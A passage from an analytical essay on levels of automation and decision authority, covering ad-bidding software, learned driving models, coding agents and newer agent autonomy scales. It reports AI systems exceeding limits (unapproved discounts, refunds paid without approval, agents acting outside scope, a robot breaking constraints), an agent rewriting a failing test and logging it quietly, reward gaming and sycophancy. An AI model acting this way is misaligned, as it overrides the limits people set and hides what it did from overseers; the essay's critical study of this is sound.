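Buying one impression adds v to the total value. It also uses up p − v/τ of the spending the constraint allows, or adds to that allowance if the impression is cheap enough. Let λ, the multiplier on the constraint, be the extra value the software could obtain if it were allowed to spend one more euro. The impression is worth buying if

v ≥ λ(p − v/τ), which means p ≤ v(1/λ + 1/τ).

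The software should therefore bid v(1/λ + 1/τ), because that bid wins exactly the impressions cheap enough to pass the test. If the daily budget can't cover them all, the software has to bid less.

Suppose a sale is worth €50 and the software estimates a 1% chance that this person will buy, so v is €0.50. If τ is 4 and λ is 10, the bid is 0.50 × (0.10 + 0.25) = €0.175. At that price the impression would return €2.86 per euro, below the target of 4. The software can still bid this much because the target applies to the average and other impressions were cheaper.

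| Impressions bought | Price each | Spending | Value of sales | Return per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €0.10 | €100.00 | €500 | 5.00 |
| 500 | €0.175 | €87.50 | €250 | 2.86 |
| All 1,500 | | €187.50 | €750 | 4.00 |

The software has met the target exactly and stayed within the budget, but the shop may have made less profit than it could have. If it earns a margin of 30% on sales before advertising costs, the first 1,000 impressions make a profit of €50. The other 500 bring in €75 of margin and cost €87.50, which reduces the profit to €37.50. The manager could avoid this by raising τ to 5, but she would have to know that the last 500 impressions lost money, and she couldn't learn that from a report that gave only the average.

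The advertiser sets τ, while the platform estimates v and adjusts λ as prices change. The platform also does much of the measurement. Performance Max uses Google's software for attribution, or deciding which ads get credit for a sale. In the example, the €750 comes from 15 sales. If five of those customers would have bought the boots anyway, the ads brought in only €500, a return of 2.67, but the report could still show a return of 4.

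Google warns that AI Max's features need automated bidding based on conversions (sales or other results the advertiser counts) to work effectively, so advertisers who want those features have little choice about using it. Meta lets advertisers set a minimum return, a cap on cost or a cap on the bid, but recommends a strategy with no cap.

### Meta's plan to automate everything

In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta could fully automate ad creation and targeting by the end of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has described a future in which an advertiser enters only a credit card number and a business goal. The marketers interviewed for Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) thought in April that this was probably much further off.

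By early November 2026 Meta had automated much of the process but had not reached Zuckerberg's version. It could already automate audiences, budgets and placements. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October Meta announced that its business assistant would be able to generate creative material, update targeting and change budgets. But *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 9 November Muse Image, a new Meta image tool, was still due to be added to the Advantage+ creative features.

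Many advertisers also didn't want software to design their ads. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch told Marketing Brew that she had not yet found a client willing to let Meta's tools do it. Advertisers seem more willing to delegate decisions about audience and budget. Another agency, Hawke Media, put 60% to 70% of its Meta spending through Advantage+ campaigns, though it complained that the campaigns steered ads toward low-quality placements.

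Mistakes in generated ads help explain the reluctance. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?* mentions an ad for the outdoor retailer REI that showed a bicycle with two handlebars. For *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, the founder of Snag, a British tights brand, showed Parisi (2026) a picture of a woman with three legs. The founder said Meta's software had also made models thinner and replaced Black models with white women, although she had opted out of every AI feature she could find.

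In other reports, the software apparently ignored limits that advertisers had set. According to *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta's tools offered customers discounts even when advertisers had turned promotions off. An unapproved discount commits the shop to a price its manager didn't choose.

Meta disputes that advertisers have lost control. A spokesperson told Marketing Brew (*Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative*, 2026) that the company tests AI versions on a small share of impressions and that advertisers can opt out at any time. Meta turned the testing off when Snag asked, but the agency Formada Social found that features it had disabled came back on. These individual complaints don't show how often AI ads run without consent. An executive at Iced Media, an agency that is an official Meta partner, told Marketing Brew she had seen no other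 cases.

The default matters even when the opt-out works. When Meta turns a feature on by default, the advertiser can veto it only if they know it exists. Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, quotes an agency supervisor who found that Meta could apply new features to ads that had already launched. The manager of the boot shop might approve an ad in May and find a different version running in July.

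In March 2026 Meta began letting advertisers save their opt-out from AI creative features for future campaigns. But in August, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, the company decided to stop letting brands choose which of its apps carried their ads.

Opting out may also cost money. Owen said she felt pressure to accept some of Meta's lower-risk suggestions in case performance suffered without them. Meta replied that its delivery system doesn't penalise advertisers for opting out, but said heavy manual control may reduce the benefits of automation. Both claims could be true, because a campaign restricted to fewer people and places has fewer cheap impressions to choose from and may pay more even if the auction doesn't penalise it.

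Meta also proposed to change who answers for mistakes. Rijo's *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026), which relies on a report in *Adweek*, says that new terms would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI changed, even through features that Meta switched on itself. Advertisers would then have had responsibility without authority, a mismatch that Sheridan warns designers against. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (2026) reports that Meta put the terms on hold. Courts in Brazil and Norway had acted against the terms after complaints from press organisations, so the pause may have had little to do with advertisers. The terms still in force make advertisers responsible for checking AI-generated content when they use or publish it.

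### Audiences that nobody chose

Researchers had shown years earlier that a platform's delivery software could produce an audience the advertiser didn't ask for. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for different jobs with the same targeting and bidding settings. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

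The researchers also tested why the images affected delivery by making some pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was predicting people's interest from the picture rather than only reacting to who clicked.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) found a different cause in *Algorithmic Bias?*, a study of an ad for careers in science and technology shown in 191 countries. They meant the ad to reach men and women equally, but about 20% more men saw it. Women who saw the ad were no less likely to click on it. They attribute the gap to auction prices, which were higher for younger women because other advertisers bid more to reach them.

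The bidding formula shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose the shop's software bids 17.5 cents for everyone, while the competing price is 15 cents for men and 20 cents for women. As in Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, the shop reaches only men even though its software values men and women equally. But higher prices for women can't explain why the lumber and cashier ads skewed in opposite directions, since both faced the same kind of competition. The platform's estimate of v probably differed between the two ads.

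Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) then compared ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Facebook's delivery of the ads was skewed by gender in line with the existing workforces. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, so ad auctions don't inevitably produce this skew.

The US Department of Justice sued Meta in 2022 over housing ads and settled the case the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed that housing ads would no longer use a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also had to build a system to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. Meta introduced the system in January 2023. It measures who has seen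 an ad so far and adjusts the ad's chances of winning later auctions.

A 2025 external audit by Imana, Korolova and colleagues found that the system reduced these differences but raised advertisers' cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers also proposed an alternative that lowered costs and reached more people in every group, which suggests that the differences could be reduced without charging advertisers more.

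The settlement put a limit on delivery that neither Meta nor the advertiser had chosen, and software now enforces that limit in each auction. The settlement covers only the United States. In France, the advocacy group Global Witness and two women's organisations complained that Facebook delivered job ads mainly to one sex even when the advertiser had not requested it. In October 2025 the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, found that the delivery system discriminated indirectly by sex and recommended that Meta correct it. Meta disagreed with the decision, which is not binding.

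Neither case depended on an advertiser choosing to exclude women or a racial group. A regulator who looked only at the advertiser's settings would have found nothing wrong in Ali and colleagues' experiment. This limitation matters more as advertisers choose fewer of the settings themselves. In March 2026 Meta was extending automated audiences to ads for housing, jobs and financial products. This could prevent some deliberate exclusion by advertisers, but it leaves more of the outcome to the software that produced the skew.

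### Two principals

In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another party acts. An automated ad campaign has two principals, because the software spends the advertiser's money and also serves the platform that owns it. The advertiser wants profitable sales, while the platform wants revenue, users who keep returning and advertisers who keep paying.

These aims are often compatible, since a shop that sells more boots may buy more ads. But in the bidding example, the last 500 impressions reduced the shop's profit by €12.50 and increased the platform's revenue by €87.50. The platform also supplies bidding software to rival shops, so the same company may adjust λ for several bidders in one auction, run the auction and report the results to all of them.

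Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026. Meta (2026) reported 10% more ad impressions and a 14% higher average price per ad for that quarter. Prices could have risen because automated bidding made advertisers overpay or because better targeting made each impression worth more. An advertiser would need an independent measure of the extra sales from her ads to tell which had happened.

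Because an advertiser can leave, the platform has a reason not to overcharge her. Snag's founder said the brand was looking to move some of its spending away from Meta. But an ads consultant who had encountered the same AI mistakes told Business Insider that Meta was still the best platform because it had the best data. An advertiser who believes that can't threaten to leave as credibly.

A campaign has two principals, so anyone applying the ten levels or the four stages to it has to decide which human to rate. Suppose Meta changes the default for generated backgrounds from off to on. The shop's manager used to approve each picture (level 5), but the software now alters pictures without asking her (level 7 or 8). Meta's staff don't approve each picture either, so they would be at a similar level. Yet they chose the new default, which gives Meta more control over the pictures of every advertiser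 who doesn't change it back.

Suppose the shop instead buys its bidding software from an independent company. The new software makes the same predictions, uses the same formula and bids without prior approval. Its level of automation and its profile across the four stages are the same, but its maker earns nothing when the shop spends another €87.50 on impressions that lose money.

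## Where the schemes break down for learned systems

The experimental arm at MIT in the 1970s repeated movements that an operator had recorded, and anyone who read its program knew what it would do next. The software an advertising platform uses to estimate whether someone will buy walking boots is a learned system, meaning that its rule for acting comes from data or feedback and was not written by a designer. Engineers chose an objective and past data, and a training procedure adjusted the software until its predictions fitted the data.

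The ten levels and the four stages rest on five assumptions, which hold fairly well for written programs:

- A designer assigns known functions to the machine, and any deciding it does happens while it runs.
- An observer can tell the stages of a decision apart.
- The assignment stays the same until someone changes it.
- One level or profile fits the whole of a job.
- The machine keeps to its part.

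Researchers had already relaxed some of these assumptions. In Clamann's experiment, for instance, control passed between the person and the computer during the task, but Clamann had fixed beforehand which function could be transferred and what the computer would do when it had control.

### Decisions made during training

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images and other sensor data into steering and acceleration. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how companies train one in two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the model learns to predict what human drivers did in recorded traffic. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated. It receives a numerical reward for outcomes such as wider safety margins, smoother changes of speed and fewer interventions by the supervising driver.

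When a car learns to drive from recordings, its developers settle some of its choices long before a customer gets in. Suppose a traffic light turns amber when the car could lawfully either stop or continue. In 1,000 recordings of this situation, 600 drivers stopped, so a model that copies the most common action will stop. The company then decides to train only on its smoothest drivers, who made 400 of the recordings and drove on in 220 of them. The retrained model will drive on. Whoever chose the filter decided what every car in the fleet does at such a light, perhaps without thinking about traffic lights. The car's level of automation is the same with either set of recordings.

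The reward for fewer interventions gives supervising drivers some influence too. If many of them brake at the same kind of junction, later versions of the model may learn to slow down there. A driver who takes over vetoes the car's decision on her own trip and also helps decide, in a small way, how other people's cars behave. But the same reward could also teach a model to make mistakes that drivers are slower to notice, because a count of interventions would not distinguish this from making fewer mistakes.

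Learned systems can also acquire through training the value judgments that engineers once had to write down. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, on why the company gave up its older code, which engineers had built in separate parts. That code was easier to debug, he said, but "codifying human values was really difficult". An engineer writing rules has to state how much a smoother ride is worth compared with a quicker one, whereas a trained system can learn that tradeoff from recordings and rewards without anyone stating it.

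Sometimes the main influence on a system is another model. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends music on Yandex Music, a streaming service. The researchers trained its ranking component only to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher" model, which took too much computation to run for every listener. A profile of the running system would leave out the teacher because it never serves listeners, even though its scores largely determine what they see first.

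As a defender of the levels could point out, people have always made decisions before a machine runs, and the right to set the objective and limits covers some of them. It covers the credit committee's cut-off of 600 in the earlier example and rewards that somebody wrote down, but not the choice of recordings. Both versions of the driving model had the same objective, to copy human drivers, but they behaved differently at the light because of the choice of data. The committee could also read its cut-off, whereas the company would have to test its model to find out what it had decided about amber lights by choosing those recordings.

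### One network from camera to steering wheel

Older self-driving cars fit the four stages well. Sensors collect data, a perception module lists nearby objects, a prediction module forecasts where they will go, a planning module picks a path and a control module follows it. Each module's output goes to the next, and an engineer can read it. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced this chain with a single network and eliminated thousands of lines of written rules. Training adjusts every part of such a network together, so its intermediate representations suit the driving task as a whole and need not match any stage a person would recognise.

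*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) observes that the lack of intermediate outputs makes it hard to find where an error began. Without those outputs, it is also hard to tell a mistake about facts from a disagreement about values, which was the distinction at issue between the physician and the designers of her treatment software.

Suppose a car passes a cyclist without slowing down, and the cyclist swerves into its path. A planner that weighs the two options will slow down if p × H is greater than D, where p is the probability of a swerve, H is the harm of a collision and D is the penalty for slowing down. One planner might estimate p at 1% and treat H as 50 times D. Another might estimate p at 20% and treat H as only four times D. The expected harm is 0.5 D for the first and 0.8 D for the second, so neither slows down. The first underestimated the danger,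 while the second gave too little weight to the cyclist's life. In a modular car, an engineer could check the forecast and the planner's weights separately, but an end-to-end network may not contain either number in a form that anyone can find.

Recommendation systems are also merging separate stages into single models. *OneRec* (2025) describes the usual system as a cascade of one stage that retrieves candidates and two that rank them, and proposes a single model to replace it. Gryphon-v2 replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, and the number of active users rose by 1.41% in a live experiment. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes an advertising model that goes further, combining the choice of ad material, the allocation of ad space and the calculation of payment. An advertiser who thought she had paid too much would find it harder to tell which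 of the three had gone wrong.

The best defence of the stages is that engineers can define them by a system's outputs, whatever happens inside. Gryphon-v2 is a single model, but one part generates a list of candidates and another scores them, so proposing and choosing remain separate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built and examined a driving model that also separates the two. It proposes several paths, scores each one and picks the path with the lowest score.

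Gagvani and colleagues also trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's internal activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, and the researchers could tell from these groups alone, with 98.3% accuracy, whether the car was to go straight, turn left or turn right. But the route instruction was one of the model's inputs, so this result shows only that the instruction was still readable deep in the network. It doesn't show that the network analysed the road separately from choosing a path.

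Other results from the same experiment are better evidence. Some features responded when the researchers edited a traffic light or stop sign in the picture, and turning individual features up or down changed the planned path or braking in predictable ways. But only about a third of the variation in the features involved the camera image, and the rest came from the route instruction and the car's recent motion. The researchers also tested the model on recorded scenes, where its choices could not affect what happened next.

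Companies can build the boundary in from the start. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers train end to end but that also produces readable descriptions of objects and the road. Waymo (2026) adds that a separate safety system, itself based on AI, checks every path the driving system proposes. Waymo has a commercial interest in criticising purely end-to-end systems, as one of its vice-presidents did in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), because it competes with companies that favour them. Its design does show that a system can be trained end to end and still have its proposed paths checked and rejected before the car follows them.

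Defining stages by outputs therefore preserves the boundary between choosing an action and carrying it out, provided the system produces a plan before it acts. It preserves the boundary between analysis and choice much less well, because a single score for a path combines what the model predicts with how much each outcome matters. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) tries to break such scores into concepts people can understand. Without such a breakdown, a safety system could reject the path past the cyclist, but nobody would know whether to correct the forecast or the values placed on the outcomes.

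### When behaviour changes and the level does not

Retraining can change a system while all its settings stay the same. Yandex Music updates its live model from recent listening and refreshes the teacher model daily, so listeners on Friday have a slightly different system from the one they had on Monday. Tesla's software began using sound and gained several seconds of memory in versions 13 and 14, but the driver's official role was still to watch the road and be ready to take over.

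*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) mentions a widely noticed change in ChatGPT, which became so agreeable that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophanty and annoying". A chatbot that gives advice is at level 4 whether it criticises a bad plan or praises it. But someone who had counted on it to raise objections would have lost a check on her decisions without being told.

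People's habits can also change the division of work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which, as noted earlier, found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. It also measured how long the agent worked before stopping. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

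Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may therefore have intervened less because they had less to correct, rather than because they had stopped paying attention.

Turn length is a rough measure of authority, because faster models shorten turns and more ambitious users lengthen them by setting longer jobs. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. The comparison between new and experienced users is also imperfect, since people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who gave up after ten.

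None of this is a serious problem if we classify sessions instead of products. A user who switches on automatic approval moves her sessions from level 5 to level 7 or 8, and the scale records the change correctly. The mistake was giving Claude Code one fixed level. But keeping the classification current requires data that few people have. Even Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in its own product. When other companies build agents on its models, it sees individual actions and can't reliably connect them into jobs.

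Classifying sessions doesn't reveal the change in the agreeable chatbot either, because it would have been at level 4 in every session, before and after the change. To detect it, someone would have to test the chatbot's advice on the same questions at different times.

### One job at several levels

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote Anthropic's description of agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The person sets a goal, and the agent breaks it into subtasks as it goes along, including some the person may never have thought of.

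Suppose a developer asks an agent to add gift vouchers to a shop's website.

| What the agent does | Level |
|---|---|
| Describes two ways to store the vouchers and asks the developer to pick one | 3 |
| Edits nine files and then lists the changes | 7 |
| Rewrites an old test that now fails, and records this only in a log | 8 |
| Asks permission before putting the new version online | 5 |

No single level describes this job, and the average of 5.75 doesn't match any of its steps. The developer never mentioned the old test, but if it was failing because the vouchers had broken something, the level 8 decision may have been the most important one in the job.

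Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and classified each as made by the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

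These shares are much closer to a measure of authority than a level is, but they count decisions without weighing them. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions, the person would make 7 + 6 = 13 of the 40, or about a third. But a single decision, such as what to build or whether to run a command that deletes a database, could matter more than dozens of others. Another limitation is that the judge was a language model reading a transcript, which may not show what the person had already decided in her head.

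The agent also has some control over when the person gets to decide. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to request approval. An agent that determines which questions reach the person holds part of the allocation authority. The person can interrupt at any time, but she has to know when there is a reason to. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

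Conventional automation also moves between levels. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had given their pilots strict definitions of levels. The airlines dropped the definitions after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form an ordered series of levels. Parasuraman and his co-authors could reasonably reply that a designer should rate each function separately. That works in a cockpit, where the functions are known before takeoff, but nobody could have listed the functions in the voucher job until the agent had finished.

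### Outside the assigned part

A level of automation describes what a machine is supposed to do. Hand-written programs can depart from that, as Knight Capital's order router did when old code started running again. An agent trained to reach goals can also find a useful step that nobody listed, and it may be able to take that step if its tools permit more than its instructions do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents had acted outside the scope they were given that year.

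Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no level for a machine that exceeds the authority its designer gave it, such as one assigned level 5 that acts as though it were at level 10, or one that performs a function it was never assigned. The closest match is level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person, but a designer grants that authority.

Mirsky is unusual in building departures from instructions into a scale. She rates agents' autonomy from 0 to 5 and adds a parallel scale of "intelligent disobedience", assuming that agents stay committed to a lasting mission and to their human partners. At level 2, an agent might refuse an unsafe command, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic. At level 4, an agent has full autonomy within constraints, so it disobeys by breaking a constraint. Her example is a warehouse robot that goes through the perimeter fence to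 carry explosives away from a fire.

The two examples involve different decision rights. The dog vetoes one action and leaves its handler free to choose another, whereas the robot overrides limits that somebody else had the right to set. Mirsky is right that overriding them could sometimes lead to a better outcome, but the warehouse owner can then no longer describe the robot's authority by citing those limits.

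A manager who hears that an agent is at level 5 is likely to conclude that nothing happens without approval. Whether that is true also depends on how reliably the agent keeps to its instructions and what stops it if it doesn't. One could object that a classification of intended functions shouldn't have to predict malfunctions, just as a car's top speed is a useful figure even though its brakes may fail. The objection is fair if people read a level only as a statement of permission, but the manager is likely to read it as a prediction too.

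### One support agent, three classifications

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints, including refund requests. Three people classify how it handles refunds. One reads the design documents, another checks what the agent's account can do, and a third studies the logs of last month's 1,000 refunds.

| Evidence | What it shows | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | The agent proposes each refund and a member of staff approves it | 5 |
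| Permissions | The agent's account can pay refunds of up to €200 by itself; the finance team receives a list every night | 7 |
| Logs | Staff approved 380 refunds; 540 went ahead when nobody answered within ten minutes; the agent paid 80 without asking | Mostly 6, with some at 5 and 7 |

None of the three has made a mistake. The documents record who has formal authority over refunds, the permissions show what the agent could do if it didn't follow its instructions, and the logs show what it did. A manager who wants to know whether her staff decide on refunds should start with the logs, which show that they actively approved only 38% of them. The permissions are more useful if she is worried about the worst the agent could do.

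The 540 refunds that went ahead after ten minutes could easily come from one overlooked setting. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines AutoGen, a widely used framework for building agents. AutoGen has a setting for how often an agent consults a person, with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Even under "always", the agent may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An inspector who read only the setting's value would conclude that the person has a right of approval, when she may have only a veto.

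Cihon and colleagues proposed rating agents by reading their code, which is cheaper and safer than running them. Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen for the actions each could take, its access to other systems, and how people could direct and monitor it. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.30 for the actions an application could take, partly because developers can add their own tools. So the second of the shop's three classifications is less certain than it looks. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that reading code can't show how an agent adapts to its users or to events.

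The logs don't show how many of the 380 approvals involved a careful look at the case. Logs from December might also look different, since staff are busier then and more requests run out of time. The 80 direct payments broke the rule in the design documents, but the logs alone don't show why. The agent may have treated them as corrections to earlier refunds, or an engineer may have told it to skip approval for small amounts and never updated the documents.

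### What better records could repair

Kaber hoped that finer levels and better data would answer the critics. Jamieson and Skraaning replied by quoting Nehemiah Jordan, who suspected in 1963 that work on function allocation was stuck because of faulty concepts rather than a lack of facts. Their debate was about how well levels predict human performance, but the same question of concepts or facts applies to how well levels describe authority. One test is to imagine a perfect record of everything a system and its users do while it runs, and ask whether a level or profile based on that record would be accurate.

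Reporting a distribution of levels instead of a single number would mostly account for changes over time and variation within a job. The levels would still mean what Sheridan and Verplank intended. A shop could report that 38% of refunds were at level 5, 54% at level 6 and 8% at level 7, and update the figures every month. Anthropic's count of who made which decisions is an early version of such a record.

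Even a perfect record of what the car and its driver do at the amber light would not show the decisions made in training, such as an engineer's choice to filter the recordings. To account for these decisions, a description of authority has to cover the people who chose the data, the rewards and any teacher model, as well as the person and the computer at the moment of action. Neither scheme includes the people who made these choices, and adding more levels to the ten-level scale would not change that.

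Merged stages are a harder case. Engineers can already record every number inside a driving network, but they can't yet say which numbers amount to a forecast and which to a preference. If work like that of Gagvani and colleagues succeeds, the problem will prove to be one of measurement. If some networks contain no such division, the question of which stage made the mistake about the cyclist has no answer for them, and engineers will have to describe those networks by their inputs, their outputs and what can block them.

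Even a perfect record of an agent's actions can show that it acted outside its scope only if someone wrote the scope down. In the refund example, we can identify the 80 direct payments as departures because the design documents set out the scope. Many people give an agent a goal without saying what it may not do, and then no record of its behaviour can show whether it took authority or was given it.

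## Newer scales written for AI agents

Researchers and companies have written several scales for AI agents, many modelled on SAE J3016, the standard carmakers use to describe driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces graded levels from Sheridan and Verplank's undersea table to the driving levels, which it cites as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

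### Driving levels and the duty to take over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published J3016 in 2014. As Cihon and colleagues summarise it, a car's level of automation depends on how restricted its operating conditions are, who performs the driving task and who serves as the fallback.

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
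|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

A car may steer and brake in the same way at levels 2 and 3. But at level 2 the driver must watch the road the whole time, while at level 3 she may look away until the system asks her to take over. A car that can drive itself across a city is therefore still at level 2 if its driver has to supervise it.

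The driving levels are mainly a scale of responsibility. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature, so a driver who falls asleep at level 2 doesn't change the level. J3016 treats the choice of destination as separate from the driving task. A taxi whose passenger chooses the destination and a delivery van whose company chooses it can both be at level 4.

J3016 covers part of the right to withdraw delegation. A level 3 system gives up control as soon as the driver asks, whereas a level 4 system may delay doing so.

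### Levels named after the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They illustrate all five of their levels with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
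|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research and finds the sources; the agent suggests searches and writes summaries on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work; the user can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further; the user can request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, access keys and confirmation of the report's format |
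| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, so the developer can choose its autonomy separately from its capability. The developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a simple one run calculations all day without asking. This improves on scales on which a more capable system automatically counts as more autonomous.

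The user loses different rights at different steps between levels. From L2 to L3, she may lose the ability to take the work back. From L3 to L4, she loses much of her influence over the options. An L3 agent might ask what she wants in a report, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it.

An approver at L4 does not have to be a person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever or whatever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. In one of their examples, a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent. If the medical agent is at L4, the chatbot could approve its actions without any person seeing them.

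Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. To determine the level, an evaluator would first run the agent on benchmark tasks without help. If the agent reached a set success rate, it would be at L5. Otherwise the evaluator would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reached that rate.

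This test partly measures capability, which their definition was meant to exclude. Suppose the required success rate is 80%. An agent that asks for advice whenever it is stuck completes 70% of tasks alone and 85% with advice, so it is at L3. If a better model raises its unaided success rate to 82%, the agent moves to L5, even though its developer hasn't changed when it asks for advice.

Liu and colleagues use the five levels to assess risk, but they leave the choice of level to the organisation's assessor. Their framework also scores twelve other dimensions, including which actions the agent may take, whether anyone can reverse them and whether the agent controls other agents. The highest score on any one of these dimensions makes the agent high-risk. An L2 agent that can carry out whole financial transactions is therefore high-risk, even though its user works closely with it.

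### Either party as the decision-maker

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes how one person and one AI can share a task, using a "tensor", or description along eight dimensions. The AI integration dimension is whether the AI substitutes for the person's effort or complements it. Decision-making authority is a separate dimension, covering which of the two holds the decision rights and how much the other contributes.

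One authority scale has 20 types. Ten have a person as decision-maker and are numbered by degree of augmentation, and the other ten have an AI as decision-maker and are numbered by degree of automation.

| What the other party does | Person decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Offers many options, a few or one | Augmentation 10, 9, 8 | Automation 1, 2, 3 |
| Approves the decision | Augmentation 7 | Automation 4 |
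| Can veto the decision | Augmentation 6 | Automation 5 |
| Hears of it always, on request, or if the decision-maker chooses | Augmentation 5, 4, 3 | Automation 6, 7, 8 |
| Does not hear of it | Augmentation 2 | Automation 9 |
| Has no part | Augmentation 1 | Automation 10 |

Nine of these types have no counterpart among the ten levels. In the most useful ones, a machine approves or vetoes a person's decision. For example, risk-check software that blocks a trader's order fits augmentation 6.

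Approval by a person is harder to classify. Doshi and Moore list it as automation 4, where the AI holds the decision rights, but Inagaki considers the person the final authority in the same arrangement. When an AI suggests a single option and a person then decides, Doshi and Moore classify it as augmentation 8. A physician who accepts the one treatment an AI recommends could fit either type. One way to tell them apart is to check whether she could have prescribed something else or could only refuse, although Doshi and Moore don't propose this test.

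Doshi and Moore leave the rating to the judgment of a manager or researcher and demonstrate it with two published studies of call centres. In one, an AI phoned people to find potential customers for a financial product, and staff used its list without checking it. In the other, an AI suggested replies, and human agents chose whether to use them. They rate the AI's autonomy higher in the first study. Neither rating covers who decided what the centre would sell.

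### The strongest action without a new human decision

Companies also use AI to find and repair faults in online services. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rates these systems by the strongest thing each does without a new human decision.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Scores or ranks data that people supply |
| L1 | Explains and recommends, while a person chooses the evidence and acts |
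| L2 | Chooses its own queries but cannot change the service |
| L3 | Prepares or carries out a limited action that a person has explicitly approved |
| L4 | Carries out reversible actions of a kind that people approved in advance |

This scale separates authority from capability more clearly than most. A system that can diagnose complicated faults is at L2 if it can only read data, while a simple program that automatically restarts a failed service could be at L4.

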